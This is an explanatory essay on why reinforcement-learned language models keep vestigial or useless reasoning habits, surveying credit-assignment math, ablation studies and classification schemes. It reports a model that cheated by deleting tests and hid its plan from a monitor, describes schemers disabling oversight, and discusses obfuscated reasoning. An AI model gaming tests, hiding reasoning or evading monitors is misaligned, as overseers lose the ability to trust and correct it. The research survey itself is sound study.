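7/8 × (1/8 × 7/8) × (success rate with the tic − success rate without it)

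which is about 0.096 times the difference in success rates. With no difference there is no expected push. If the tic somehow raised the success rate from 50% to 60%, the expected push would be about +0.01.

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, prove more generally that the expected credit for a token is proportional to how much it changes the probability of success, at least when groups are large. This is compatible with the complaint about identical credit, because filler in a successful rollout still gets as much credit as the decisive step in a single update. Over many updates, the credit for the filler cancels out while the credit for the decisive step accumulates.

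The result also applies to words that accompany success without contributing to it. Suppose a model often writes "Aha" after finding the key step in a problem. Most attempts that contain "Aha" succeed, but once an attempt has found the step, it is equally likely to succeed with or without the word. The expected push on "Aha" at that point is therefore zero.

### How useless habits spread anyway

Training can make "Aha" more common even though no update favours the word. Suppose the model writes it in half of the attempts that find the key step, and in no others. If training raises the share of attempts that find the step from 20% to 60%, the share that contain "Aha" rises from 10% to 30%. The word is a spandrel, a by-product that spreads with the useful step.

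Shared weights can have a similar effect. Suppose one weight makes the model more likely both to show its working in steps and to begin with "Right then". If showing the working leads to more correct answers, training will increase the weight, and the model will also say "Right then" more often. Training does not discourage the phrase, because the phrase itself does not lower the score.

A tic can also spread by drift, because random pushes that average zero rarely cancel exactly. After 100 groups in which "Right then" appeared once, the net push would typically be about 0.0625 × √100 = 0.625, up or down. With the same unrealistic step size of 1, that would take the tic from 12.5% to about 21% or 7%. The effect is smaller in larger groups, just as genetic drift is weaker in large populations. With 64 attempts per group instead of eight, the typical random push is a little over a third as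 large. Skinner's explanation of his pigeons' routines, if right, describes a similar process.

Drift can also entrench a habit. If all eight attempts begin with "Right then", the pushes on the tic cancel exactly, whichever attempts succeed. Comparing attempts can only change a habit that some of them lack, so a tic that has spread to every attempt will stay until the model happens to leave it out. This is true even of a habit that lowers the score.

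The pushes in real training may not balance perfectly. Most versions of the algorithm use clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, while one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) discusses the suggestion that this favours answers the model was already likely to give, but describes the findings on random rewards as conflicting. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training with clipping and random rewards consistently makes models' outputs less varied. A common tic might then become more common even though the reward carried no information. The algorithm would be pushing in a particular direction, so this would not be pure drift.

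The remaining possibility is that the reward favours the habit, as it did with the goblins. The grader might give higher scores to answers that contain the tic, or the tic might make a correct answer more likely. In the second case the habit is useful at first, but it can persist after it stops helping.

### Vestigial reasoning

In the 2025 post *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Caleb Biddulph applies the idea of a vestige to chains of thought. He thinks much of their text is there because similar text was correlated with reward during training, even if it did not cause the right answer. He had previously expected reinforcement learning to make a model's reasoning efficient, so that every token helped.

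His main example is a model that approves or rejects loan applications and earns reward by following a rule it hasn't been told, such as approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. At first, the model sometimes approves a Canadian by luck, and the update reinforces whatever reasoning it wrote in that attempt, even if the reasoning never mentioned Canada. In a few attempts, it writes that the applicant is Canadian and that this favours approval. Writing this makes it very likely to approve, so these attempts earn more reward and the remark becomes more common.

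Meanwhile, the model may learn to get from the nationality on the form to the right answer in a single forward pass (one run of the network, which produces one token). The remark about Canada then no longer affects the score, so training stops changing how common it is, and the model keeps making it about as often as before. Biddulph describes this as a race between explicit and implicit reasoning, and says that what the model goes on writing depends on where the race stands when training settles. When Andy Arditi made a model trained this way answer without any reasoning, most of its answers still followed the rule.

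Pang and Wang's result best supports the part of this account about behaviour that was once useful. The remark about Canada originally made the right answer more likely, so training tended to reinforce it, and it later stopped helping, which makes it a vestige in the strict sense. One lucky attempt can also reinforce text that never affected the answer, but over many attempts the expected effect of this reinforcement is zero, however often the text accompanies success. Such text would have to spread by drift or as a by-product, or survive from before reinforcement learning began.

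Some text that looks irrelevant may once have helped by keeping the model away from a worse line of thought. Biddulph considers a perverse rule that approves only applicants whose net income is negative. A model that discusses income will probably conclude that a high income is good, and answer wrongly. A model that discusses the applicant's master's degree instead will be right more often, so training reinforces this distraction. Once the model has learned the rule, the distraction no longer helps.

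He also offers a more speculative explanation of an OpenAI experiment. OpenAI trained a model on programming problems where it could cheat by deleting the tests. When OpenAI rewarded only the result, the model learned to state its plan briefly and then delete the tests. When a monitor also penalised it for mentioning the plan, it wrote a long attempt to solve the problem, then gave only a vague hint of the plan before deleting the tests.

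Biddulph suggests a simpler explanation for the long attempt than an effort to deceive the monitor or a plan hidden in code. In this account, the model first made honest attempts and sometimes gave up and deleted the tests. The monitor removed the reward whenever the model announced the deletion, which left only the attempts that ended in unannounced deletion. Training therefore reinforced the whole sequence, including the opening attempt, which no longer had any use. A commenter asked why the model could drop the opening when it was free to state its plan, but not when it had to be vague. Biddulph answered that reasoning may tend to start with some obvious kind of planning, and that the difference between the two runs could also have been chance. Checking saved copies of the model from training would help decide between these explanations.

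A chain of thought can contain vestigial reasoning and still be useful. The same commenter asked about problems that no model could solve in one pass, such as a 20-line proof. Biddulph replied that a model might learn to do five lines' worth of work in a single pass and still write all 20 lines.

### Whether a length penalty would remove it

One objection is that useless text lowers the reward if the developer penalises length. A commenter on Biddulph's post doubted that much vestigial reasoning would survive if training penalised long answers heavily, otherwise rewarded only results, and used tasks similar to those in later tests.

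In the worked example, suppose the words "Right then" lower an attempt's score by 0.02 points. The expected push on the tic is then about −0.002 instead of zero. This is small compared with the random push from a single group, typically about 0.055, but it always points the same way. After roughly 800 groups, its total would exceed the typical net effect of chance. The objection therefore seems right about text that adds length, provided some attempts omit that text and training lasts long enough. A length penalty would not affect a habit that adds no length, such as mentioning a goblin where another creature would have done.

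Some experimental evidence suggests that pressure on length changes how models reason. Pang and Wang trained a model to find inputs that would make a short computer program produce a given output. The model could work backwards from the output or try whole candidates one by one. When they cut the maximum response length from 8,000 tokens to 5,000, the model worked backwards more often on problems harder than those in training. This supports the idea that length limits favour reasoning that gets more done per token, although the experiment compared two strategies and did not measure useless text.

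Biddulph accepts the objection that a length penalty would probably fix the problem, and had said something similar in a footnote to his post. But he advises against using one because it would also give the model an incentive to pack hidden meaning into fewer words, making its reasoning harder for people to read. He says someone should test how much a penalty encourages this. He adds that vestigial reasoning can be informative in the way that fossils are. In the loan example, a penalty would probably lead the model to write no reasoning at all, which would remove some evidence, though unreliable, of how the model once reached its answers.

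Another approach is to stop giving every token the same credit. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) starts from the idea that a step deserves more credit when it contributes to the final answer and later reasoning uses its information. This targets redundant text more directly than a length penalty, which also penalises steps the model needs.

### The temptation to find a purpose

Gould and Lewontin criticised biologists' general practice of dividing an organism into traits, inventing a purpose for each, and replacing any explanation that failed with another of the same kind. They did not deny that natural selection was the most important cause of evolution. They objected that biologists accepted a purpose because it was plausible, even though someone can always think of a plausible purpose.

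One of Gould and Lewontin's examples is David Barash's study of mountain bluebirds. Barash placed a stuffed male near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the females laid eggs and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the dummy and their own mates the first time, but much less the later times. Barash concluded that males guard against infidelity when they could still lose offspring to a rival. Gould and Lewontin point out that the males might simply have recognised the dummy. Barash could have tested this by showing it to other males for the first time after the eggs were laid. When Morton and colleagues repeated the study with a related species, the males never attacked their mates after inspecting the dummy. Morton and colleagues still accepted Barash's explanation, and suggested that males of their species avoided driving away a mate because replacements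 were scarce.

People can easily invent purposes for what a model writes. If it writes "Wait, let me check that", the obvious explanation is that the words help it catch mistakes. If removing them makes no difference, someone might propose that they reassure the reader or give the model time to compute something. Either could be true, but the model may also write the phrase only because it was common in the training text and later training never removed it.

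Biddulph recommends asking why the text in a chain of thought was correlated with high reward during training, instead of how it helps the model. This is a better question because it allows for text that was once useful but no longer is. But it still assumes that the text was correlated with high reward, and a habit that spread by drift or was there from the start may not have been. It is safer to check first whether the habit became more common during training.

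Saphra similarly proposes that researchers examine several saved copies from different stages of training, rather than only the finished model. Saphra's group had found that text classifiers trained from different random starting points fell into clusters that generalised differently. To test whether one cluster merely contained slower learners that would later join the other, the group looked at earlier copies. The models most typical of each cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, which counted against that explanation. *Interpretability Creationism* also acknowledges that researchers have to intervene to establish what causes a behaviour, because watching it develop is not enough.

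## Schemes for classifying unexplained behaviour

When a model repeats one word ten times in its chain of thought, the repetition might be a by-product of training, a leftover from an earlier stage, or something that still helps the model. The schemes researchers have proposed for sorting such cases differ in what they classify. Tinbergen's scheme, from biology, classifies the questions people can ask about any behaviour. A more recent typology lists possible causes of strange reasoning text, and the behavioral selection model groups the motives that could produce rewarded behaviour.

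### Tinbergen's four questions

The biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen shared the 1973 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for founding ethology, the study of animal behaviour. He distinguished four questions about why an animal behaves as it does. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), in *Machine behaviour*, adapted them to machines:

- Mechanism: what produces the behaviour now? A driverless car changes lanes as it does because of its driving algorithm, but also because of how accurately its sensors detect other cars.
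- Development: how did this particular machine acquire the behaviour? A trading program that learns from the market's response to its own trades can pick up peculiar short-term strategies.
- Function: which effects of the behaviour make machines that show it more common? Cars that did not put their own passengers' safety first might sell badly.
- Evolution: what does the behaviour owe to earlier machines? Some algorithms attend to certain features only because those features mattered in early successful applications.

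Mechanism and development concern how a behaviour comes about, while function and evolution concern why behaviour of that kind exists. The two kinds of answer are compatible, and a full explanation includes both. For example, a bird sings its song both because it learned it and because of its species' history.

Each kind of explanation predicts that a different change would alter the behaviour. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, when asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as if it were human. They explain this by the model's development. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many characters, most of them human, and later training refines one of these into the assistant. If so, changing the characters in the training text should change the assistant. They cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues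 in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text made the assistant behave better.

An explanation by function would instead be that customers prefer assistants that talk this way, so companies keep them. In that case, the phrasing should become rarer if customers' tastes change. Evolution may matter more for emotional language. Marks and colleagues think an assistant could copy this language from earlier assistants whose writing is now in the training text. If so, a model trained only on text from before chatbots should use less of it.

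Reinforcement learning is hard to place in this scheme. It changes a single model, as learning changes a single animal, but it works by favouring some of the model's attempts over others, which resembles natural selection in a population. Rahwan and colleagues treat a machine's learning from experience as development, and reserve "function" for effects that make machines more common in the world. By that definition, a habit could raise a model's score throughout training and still have no function, if no developer or customer ever cared about the habit.

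Tinbergen's "why" questions also differ from Anscombe's question "Why?", which is a request for a reason. The human hand has its internal structure because it evolved from a fish's fin, but that origin is not anyone's reason for doing anything. Someone could answer all four of Tinbergen's questions about a behaviour without finding out whether anything counts in its favour.

### Six causes of strange reasoning

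Tinbergen's questions apply to any behaviour. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025), a pseudonymous post on the discussion site LessWrong, considers only the odd language that can appear in a chain of thought after long reinforcement learning. In a mild example, OpenAI's model o3 used "watchers" for people who might be reading its reasoning. In a more extreme one, a model repeated words such as "illusions" and "disclaim" more than ten times. The post proposes six causes, which could act together, and suggests rough tests for them.

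The model may be developing a more efficient language, perhaps by using ordinary words in special senses that grow stranger over time. If so, removing the new terms should greatly reduce performance, because the model uses them to reason. Their frequencies should also roughly follow the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, as word frequencies in human languages do. Under this law, a word's frequency is proportional to 1/(r + b)ᵃ, where r is its rank from most to least common and a and b are constants. If a is 1 and b is 0, the tenth most common word appears a tenth as often as the most common one. A very different pattern would be evidence against a new language, but a match would be only weak evidence for one, since the psychologist George Miller pointed out in 1957 that random typing can produce a similar pattern.

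Strange words may also be spandrels, by-products that do nothing. 1a3orn compares them to red socks that an athlete keeps wearing because she once won in them. If so, removing the words should harm performance little or not at all, and an analysis of the network might show that they have unusually little influence on other tokens.

1a3orn suggests that such words spread because a reward for a whole attempt also strengthens any accidental stumble in it. But such accidents have no effect on average unless the stumble itself helps, as with the words "Right then" in the earlier example. 1a3orn's class includes both words that spread by accident alone, which is drift, and by-products in the strict sense, which spread because something ties them to good reasoning.

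In context refresh, words that express no thought still help the model think by distancing it from a line of reasoning that has got stuck. 1a3orn compares this to going for a walk. In one transcript, a model repeated three words more than ten times, wrote that it was going insane, then wrote "Let's step back" and returned to the task. If strange text has this use, it should appear in large blocks. Models with tools such as a search engine should produce less of it, because a tool call also interrupts a repetitive pattern. Removing the text should hurt performance somewhat, or at least lower pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

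Pass@k is a useful measure here because it is sensitive to variety. A model that always solves the same half of its problems and a model that solves every problem half the time both have an average success rate of 50%. With ten attempts at each problem, the repetitive model still solves half of them, while the varied one solves about 99.9%.

Deliberate obfuscation, in which a model writes strangely to hide its reasoning from people, should increase when the model expects them to be checking. But o3 used "marinade" less on puzzles about alignment, at 6,943 times its rate in ordinary text, than on science puzzles, at 8,344 times.

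Natural drift means that the language changes at random, as it might among people isolated on an island for four centuries. The new language is no better than the old one, so penalizing a model for straying from normal language should not hurt its performance. DeepSeek did something similar when it rewarded its model R1 for keeping its reasoning in the intended language, and performance fell slightly. 1a3orn infers that drift is probably not the whole explanation. Most of the change could still be drift, though, since losing a few useful novelties would be enough to cause a small drop.

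A commenter on the post also doubted that drift was likely, because common training methods penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. The commenter added that this penalty could preserve useless behaviour. A program trained this way to land a simulated spacecraft may keep firing its rockets after landing, because it started out firing them at random.

The last cause is what 1a3orn calls conflicting shards, meaning two learned routines that work separately but produce nonsense together. People hesitate, for example, when asked to name the ink colour of a word that names a different colour. If this explanation is right, strange language should appear mainly on unusual questions, especially ones that combine two difficult topics rarely found together. It should not increase much over training, since practice should resolve the conflicts.

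1a3orn arranges these causes on a two-axis chart, by whether the strange language is useful and whether it expresses thought. A better language does both, while a spandrel does neither. Context refresh is useful but doesn't express thought. Drifted language expresses thought, but its strangeness brings no advantage. 1a3orn admits that the chart is probably too neat, but argues that most speculation has concentrated on useful thought and neglected the other possibilities.

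"Useful" is ambiguous here, because words can be useful even if their strangeness is not. A French proof would be just as good in English, but deleting its French words would ruin it. Deleting drifted words should likewise hurt performance, because the model is reasoning with them, so a removal test can't distinguish drift from a better language. Replacing the strange words with plain equivalents could distinguish the two, if someone could work out what the words meant.

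A small fall in performance after tokens are removed is also hard to interpret, because it would fit both spandrels and context refresh. Jozdien, a commenter who was finishing a paper on illegible reasoning, expected a small fall even if the removed tokens expressed nothing. Each token gives the model another forward pass in which to compute something. Removing tokens also leaves the model with text unlike what it normally produces, which could itself hurt performance.

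A word may also move between classes during training. 1a3orn imagines tokens that begin as spandrels, spread further because they happen to refresh the context, and eventually become part of an efficient way of reasoning. A test on the finished model would show only the last stage.

### The behavioral selection model

1a3orn's classes concern what a piece of text does. The behavioral selection model, which the AI safety researchers Mallen and Shlegeris proposed in December 2025, concerns the motives behind what a model does. It treats training as selection among cognitive patterns, the parts of a model's processing that influence its actions. A causal graph shows how a pattern's actions can lead to its own survival. For a model that learns to write code, a simplified path through the graph would be:

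1. A pattern leads the model to write code that handles only the cases in a test.
2. The code passes the test.
3. The grader gives the attempt a high reward.
4. The training algorithm strengthens the pattern that led to the code.
5. The pattern still influences what the model does after release.

Training should favour the patterns whose actions do most to bring about the last step. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three families of such patterns, which differ in where their aims lie on the graph. Fitness-seekers aim at influence after release, or at something just before it such as reward, for its own sake. Schemers also aim at influence after release, but only as a means to a long-term goal. Kludges aim at a collection of things that usually come earlier, such as passing the test or pleasing the user, regardless of what these lead to.

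In training, all three families could write exactly the same code. The reward depends only on the code, so training would then favour them equally. This assumes that one behaviour earns more reward than any other. If two behaviours earned equally high reward, the families might already differ in training.

After release, one outcome on the graph can occur without the others. A fitness-seeker that cared about its score might find ways to raise it that nobody had seen in training. A schemer might stop trying to please graders and instead disable the systems that people use to oversee it. A kludge would probably keep its narrow habits, and would be less likely to pursue an unfamiliar strategy competently. Similarly, selection in our ancestors' environment left some people more willing to take risks than others, and today the risk-takers are more likely to become entrepreneurs, extreme athletes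 or criminals.

Of the three families, kludges are the most relevant to behaviour without a rationale, because a narrow aim can persist after the conditions that made it useful are gone. But a kludge still involves an aim, and a verbal tic may have none, so such a tic doesn't fit easily into any of the families.

### What the model was already inclined to do

Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges can earn the same reward, so the reward does not explain which of them a model ends up with. The behavioral selection model therefore also considers priors, meaning how likely each pattern is apart from the reward it earns. For example, if an AI model almost never shows a pattern before reinforcement learning, training has few chances to reinforce it, even if the pattern would earn a high reward.

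*Physics of RL*, a post on LessWrong, studies this with a toy model. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about how to get reward and those in which it relies on skills specific to the task. If p is the share of reward-seeking attempts, s is their success rate and l is the success rate of the others, then

expected reward = p × s + (1 − p) × l

If a model seeks reward with probability p and otherwise relies on its ordinary skill, its overall success rate is ps + (1 − p)l, where s is its success rate when seeking reward and l is its success rate when using the ordinary skill. Training can raise the overall rate by making reward-seeking more common or by improving the ordinary skill. If training adjusts each probability through its logit, the gradient is p(1 − p)(s − l) with respect to the logit of p and (1 − p) × l(1 − l) with respect to the logit of l.

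Suppose reward-seeking succeeds 80% of the time and ordinary skill 50%, but only one attempt in 1,000 is reward-seeking. The push on reward-seeking is then about 0.0003, while the push on ordinary skill is about 0.25, more than 800 times as large. If both are equally easy to learn, ordinary skill will reach an 80% success rate while reward-seeking still makes up only about 0.1% of attempts. Reward-seeking will then have no advantage.

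Training on many different tasks can change this result. Suppose that a tendency to seek reward carries over fully between tasks, but ordinary skills don't. The effects of training on reward-seeking then add up across tasks. With the same figures, and the success rate of reward-seeking held at 80%, it would take over after roughly 1,200 tasks. If it began at 1% of attempts instead of 0.1%, roughly 130 tasks would be enough.

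*Physics of RL* finds the same general relation in its simulations, where a rarer pattern needs more varied training before it wins. The post warns against taking the details seriously, since nobody has yet checked the model's assumptions against real training. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* also uses a toy model to study how a language model's state before reinforcement learning affects the result, and illustrates "rich-get-richer dynamics" among other ideas.

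Priors can also explain behaviour that no later reward seems to favour. Marks and colleagues wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, which mentioned not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued with a goal of making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's later training encouraged this. Paperclips are a standard example in writing about dangerous AI, so the model probably supplied the kind of secret goal an AI in its training text would have.

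Marks and colleagues explain some strange mistakes by comparing the model to a novelist. If a character in a novel states that water boils at 50°C, the novelist may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known the right figure, or may be using the number for something else, such as a coded message. They think a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" is like the novelist who didn't know the right figure, because it is trying to portray a competent assistant and failing.

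This is plausible for counting letters, which models are known to do poorly. But if any unhuman behaviour can count as a failed portrayal, the theory becomes hard to refute. It would help to predict which mistakes a model should stop making as its abilities improve, and then check whether it stops.

### What the schemes run together

A researcher applying Tinbergen's questions to the model that repeated "illusions" would ask what triggers the repetition, how the model acquired it, whether it makes such models more common, and whether earlier models did the same. A researcher using 1a3orn's typology would remove the words and measure performance. One using the behavioral selection model would ask whether some pattern that produces the repetition also leads to reward.

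Each scheme combines things that the others separate. Rahwan and colleagues' idea of function covers both what a behaviour does for people now and what makes it spread, so it has no separate place for a behaviour that spread because it was useful but no longer is. 1a3orn's axis of usefulness has a similar problem, because it doesn't separate text that was never useful from text that used to be. The behavioral selection model distinguishes a behaviour's past reward from its present motive, but its graph is about patterns that cause their own selection and doesn't show how a habit could spread by drift or as a by-product.

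None of these schemes covers whether anything counts in favour of the behaviour. 1a3orn's comes closest, but a word can help a model earn reward when there is no other reason to write it. The behavioral selection model concerns motives, which may be bad ones.

### Four sorting questions

The following four questions are this reference's own synthesis, and none of the works above sets them out in this form:

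1. Does anything favour the behaviour?
2. Does the behaviour vary with that consideration?
3. Was it rewarded for itself?
4. Does it do work now?

The egg warning shows how explanations by causes and by reasons can differ. The table compares a model that warns only when a recipe contains raw egg with one that warns under every recipe. Both learned from graders who gave a point for the warning only when the dish contained raw egg.

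| Question | Mayonnaise, model that tracks raw egg | Mayonnaise, model that always warns | Hummus, model that always warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anything favour the warning? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the warning vary with raw egg? | Yes | No | No |
| Was it rewarded for itself? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it do work now? | Yes, if readers heed it | Yes, if readers heed it | No |

The risk of salmonella is a reason to include the warning under mayonnaise, though not a very strong one. Cleveland Clinic's *Can You Eat Raw Eggs* says that one in 20,000 eggs carries salmonella, and advises people who are 65 or older or have weak immune systems to be especially careful. If a caterer uses 100 eggs, the chance that at least one carries it is about one in 200. Even a small risk justifies the warning, because a single sentence takes very little time to read.

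Only the second question distinguishes the two models when the dish is mayonnaise. Both give a justified warning with the same history of reward, but only one gives it because the dish contains raw egg.

The answer to the third question depends on how we describe the behaviour. Ending a recipe with the egg sentence earned points in training, but warning about egg under hummus never did. The hummus warning is a by-product that spread because the same habit produced the rewarded warnings. We should therefore fix a description before looking at the training records.

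The fourth question is what would be lost without the behaviour. The warning comes after the recipe, so removing it would leave the recipe unchanged, and only the reader could lose anything. The answer can change even if the model stays the same. If shops began to sell only pasteurised eggs, the mayonnaise warning would still be one that training had rewarded for its own sake, but it would no longer protect anyone. It would then be a vestige, and there would be no reason to give it.

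The answer to the second question can be misleading if the model has mistaken hummus for a dish with raw egg, because its warnings won't match the real ingredients either. A researcher therefore has to vary both the real ingredients and what the model takes them to be.

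## Testing whether a behaviour does any work for the model

Text that a model writes before its answer might help it find the answer, whereas a warning about eggs at the end of a recipe can help only the reader. Researchers test whether the earlier text helps the model by removing it, or by disabling the parts of the network that produce it, and counting how many answers the model still gets right. If the text helps, that number should fall.

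Suppose a model that often writes "Let me check that" solves 80 problems out of 100. If it still solves 80 when a researcher deletes that sentence, the sentence was probably not helping. If it solves only 60, the sentence apparently was helping. Both conclusions assume that the deletion changed nothing else, which is hard to ensure. A model that has always written its reasoning first may do badly without it only because it has never had to answer without it.

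### Loan decisions without the reasoning

Andy Arditi's loan experiment, reported in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, has this problem. Training had rewarded a model for approving or rejecting applicants by an unstated rule, such as one based on nationality. When the model wrote its reasoning first, 99.5% of its decisions followed the rule. Arditi then began each response with the marker that opens the recommendation, so the model had to decide without writing any reasoning first. Its decisions followed the rule 73.6% of the time under the original instructions, which asked for an analysis and then a recommendation, and 81.3% of the time under instructions that asked only for a recommendation.

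Biddulph, who had predicted that the answers would be similar, concludes that the reasoning is vestigial because the network can usually do the task without it. He attributes the drop to the model being in a situation unlike its training. The rival explanation is that the reasoning text was helping the model do the task.

The 7.7-point difference between the two sets of instructions gives Biddulph some support. Neither run contained any reasoning, so the loss of reasoning can't explain the difference. It probably arose because the original instructions asked for an analysis that the model had no chance to write. That accounts for about 30% of the larger drop, and either explanation could account for the remaining 18.2 points.

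Even 81.3% is less impressive than it sounds, because with only two possible decisions, tossing a fair coin would match the rule 50% of the time. The model exceeded that rate by 49.5 points with its reasoning and by 31.3 points without it, so it kept about 63% of its advantage over chance. Under the original instructions it kept about 48%.

A further experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. A researcher could train the model to answer some other yes-or-no question immediately, such as whether an application form is complete. This would make immediate answers familiar without giving the model more training on the loan rule. If its loan decisions then followed the rule nearly every time, unfamiliarity would explain the drop. If they still followed it only 81% of the time, the reasoning was probably contributing something.

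A reader might not see what the reasoning text contributed. Biddulph mentions that a model could learn to include some indicator in its reasoning whenever an applicant is Canadian, and then use that indicator to decide. Deleting the text would then reduce accuracy, even if no reader could tell that it was related to nationality.

### Which steps change the answer

Arditi removed all the reasoning at once, which can't show whether some parts of it mattered more than others. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, score each step separately:

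1. Stop the model straight after the step and make it answer. Record the probability it gives to the answer it reached with its full reasoning.
2. Slightly change the numbers in the step and record the probability again. The difference, N, measures whether the step is necessary when the earlier steps are intact.
3. Change the numbers in the earlier steps and repeat the comparison. This difference, S, measures whether the step is sufficient to lead the model to its answer without their support.
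4. Average the sizes of the two differences, ignoring their signs. The score is ½ × (|N| + |S|).

In an invented example, a model multiplies 12 by 15, gets 180, and then checks the result by multiplying 15 by 12. If the first calculation is left intact, changing the check might lower the probability of "180" only from 0.98 to 0.96, so N is 0.02. If the first calculation is changed, the probability might be 0.70 with a correct check and 0.10 with a changed one, so S is 0.60. The score is 0.31. Testing necessity alone would have made the check look useless, even though it could have corrected an earlier mistake.

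Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it has little influence on the answer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote scored 0.005 or less, which means changing the step moved the probability of the answer by half a percentage point or less on average. The figure was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Many of these steps were intermediate calculations, and some were checks of earlier work.

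The score measures how much a step influences the answer, not how useful the step is. Because it ignores signs, a step that leads the model into a mistake counts as much as one that leads it out. The score also misses some useful steps, since it measures the answer immediately after each step. A plan such as "try small cases first" may not affect the answer at that point, but may lead the model to write the calculation that determines it.

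When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and prompted the model with the rest, it kept most of its accuracy. Deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced accuracy. This is good evidence that the answer didn't depend directly on the lowest-scoring half. But the remaining text still included whatever the deleted steps had led the model to write, so a useful plan could have been deleted without reducing accuracy.

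Retraining avoids this difficulty. Zhao and colleagues trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 shortened examples, after which the model had to write the shorter reasoning itself. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its average reasoning fell from 732 tokens to 488. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but it is a reduction of a third.) Training had also made shorter reasoning familiar to the model, so this is better evidence than deletion that much of the original text was dispensable. However, the retrained model may have learned to do internally what the longer text had done before.

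### Reasoning that people cannot read

Some chains of thought contain text that doesn't look like reasoning. Jozdien, the commenter who expected deleting meaningless tokens to reduce accuracy slightly, published a study of such text in 2025, covering 14 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3 235B and six versions of Claude. All except the Claude models sometimes lapsed into illegible text, then returned to normal language for the final answer. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, almost never did this, which suggested that reinforcement learning was the cause.

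Jozdien considered three hypotheses:

- The text is a meaningless by-product of unstable training. Removing it should then cost nothing.
- The text is a compressed or alien language in which the model reasons better than in English. Illegible attempts should then succeed more often than legible ones.
- The text doesn't express the reasoning but helps to set it off, for example by triggering forward passes in which the useful computation happens. Removing it should then cost accuracy, but illegible attempts should do no better than legible ones.

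To test these hypotheses, Jozdien cut off QwQ's reasoning where it became illegible and made the model answer from the legible part. Incorrect answers rose by 36%. In a separate test with 100 attempts at each question, the average correlation between legibility and correctness was only 0.061. Jozdien therefore favoured the third hypothesis. Jozdien calls the illegible text vestigial, but text that still helps is not strictly a vestige. 1a3orn's term "context refresh" describes it better.

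The cut removed the illegible words and everything after them. Illegible text tends to come late, and stopping a legible chain of thought before it is finished would probably reduce accuracy too. A fairer comparison would cut legible attempts at the same points, or delete only the illegible words and keep the later text.

The results for R1 have a more serious problem. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist suspected that they came from a badly configured server. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes a rerun of the experiment with Jozdien's code but a different company's copy of R1. On 100 questions, with three attempts at each, the average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no attempt scored above 5. The share of incorrect answers fell from 40.3% to 28.8% overall, and from 78% to 48% on the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible.

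Jozdien agreed that bad server settings had contaminated the results. The QwQ test may still be valid, because Jozdien thinks, though not confidently, that the Qwen results depend less on the server. Training can also produce strange text without bad server settings. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* reports that several ways of training small models on mathematics, especially with more random word choice, produced high accuracy alongside nonsensical tokens.

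R1's gibberish shows that a strange behaviour may not be learned. If a server fault produced the gibberish, there is no point in asking what training rewarded or what purpose the text used to serve. Running the same weights on another server is an easy first check.

### Whether the content matters

A chain of thought might help because of what it contains or merely because it gives the model more tokens to process. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two explanations in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, using five open models from the Qwen3 and gpt-oss families. They let each model reason about a multiple-choice question, cut the reasoning off at each tenth of its length, and made the model answer immediately. On GPQA Diamond, the models answered 30.8% to 42.3% of questions correctly with no reasoning and 49.0% to 73.1% with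 all of it.

They then replaced the reasoning with other text of the same length. The ranges below cover all five models on GPQA Diamond and on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 questions from many subjects.

| Text before the answer | Change in accuracy from no reasoning, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's own reasoning | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
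| Reasoning about another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

Random tokens gave the models as much text to process but hardly improved accuracy. Most of the gain therefore came from reasoning about the question, in an intelligible order. This is evidence against the idea that reasoning text is mostly filler. But the last part of a chain of thought often states the answer, and the model may copy it. Consistent with this, accuracy rose most steeply over the last 40% of the text. So the experiment shows that these models use information in their reasoning, but not that they needed each step to obtain it.

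Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, reached an apparently opposite result by changing the training data. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Before each solution, the training text gave a trace, or record, of a search by the standard algorithm A\*. For each square it considers, A\* adds the steps taken from the start and the estimated steps left to the goal, and it explores the square with the lowest total first. Because the rules are exact, a program can check whether a trace is a valid search of the maze.

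In one version of the training data, the researchers shuffled the traces so that each maze was paired with the search trace from a different maze but kept its correct solution. They then tested each model on 1,000 new mazes of each of five kinds, including caves carved out by a random walk.

| Training mazes and traces | Solved, mazes like those in training | Solved, caves |
|---|---|---|
| Branching mazes, no traces | 10.0% | 0.1% |
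| Branching mazes, correct traces | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Branching mazes, swapped traces | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls, correct traces | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Randomly placed walls, swapped traces | 89.1% | 95.4% |

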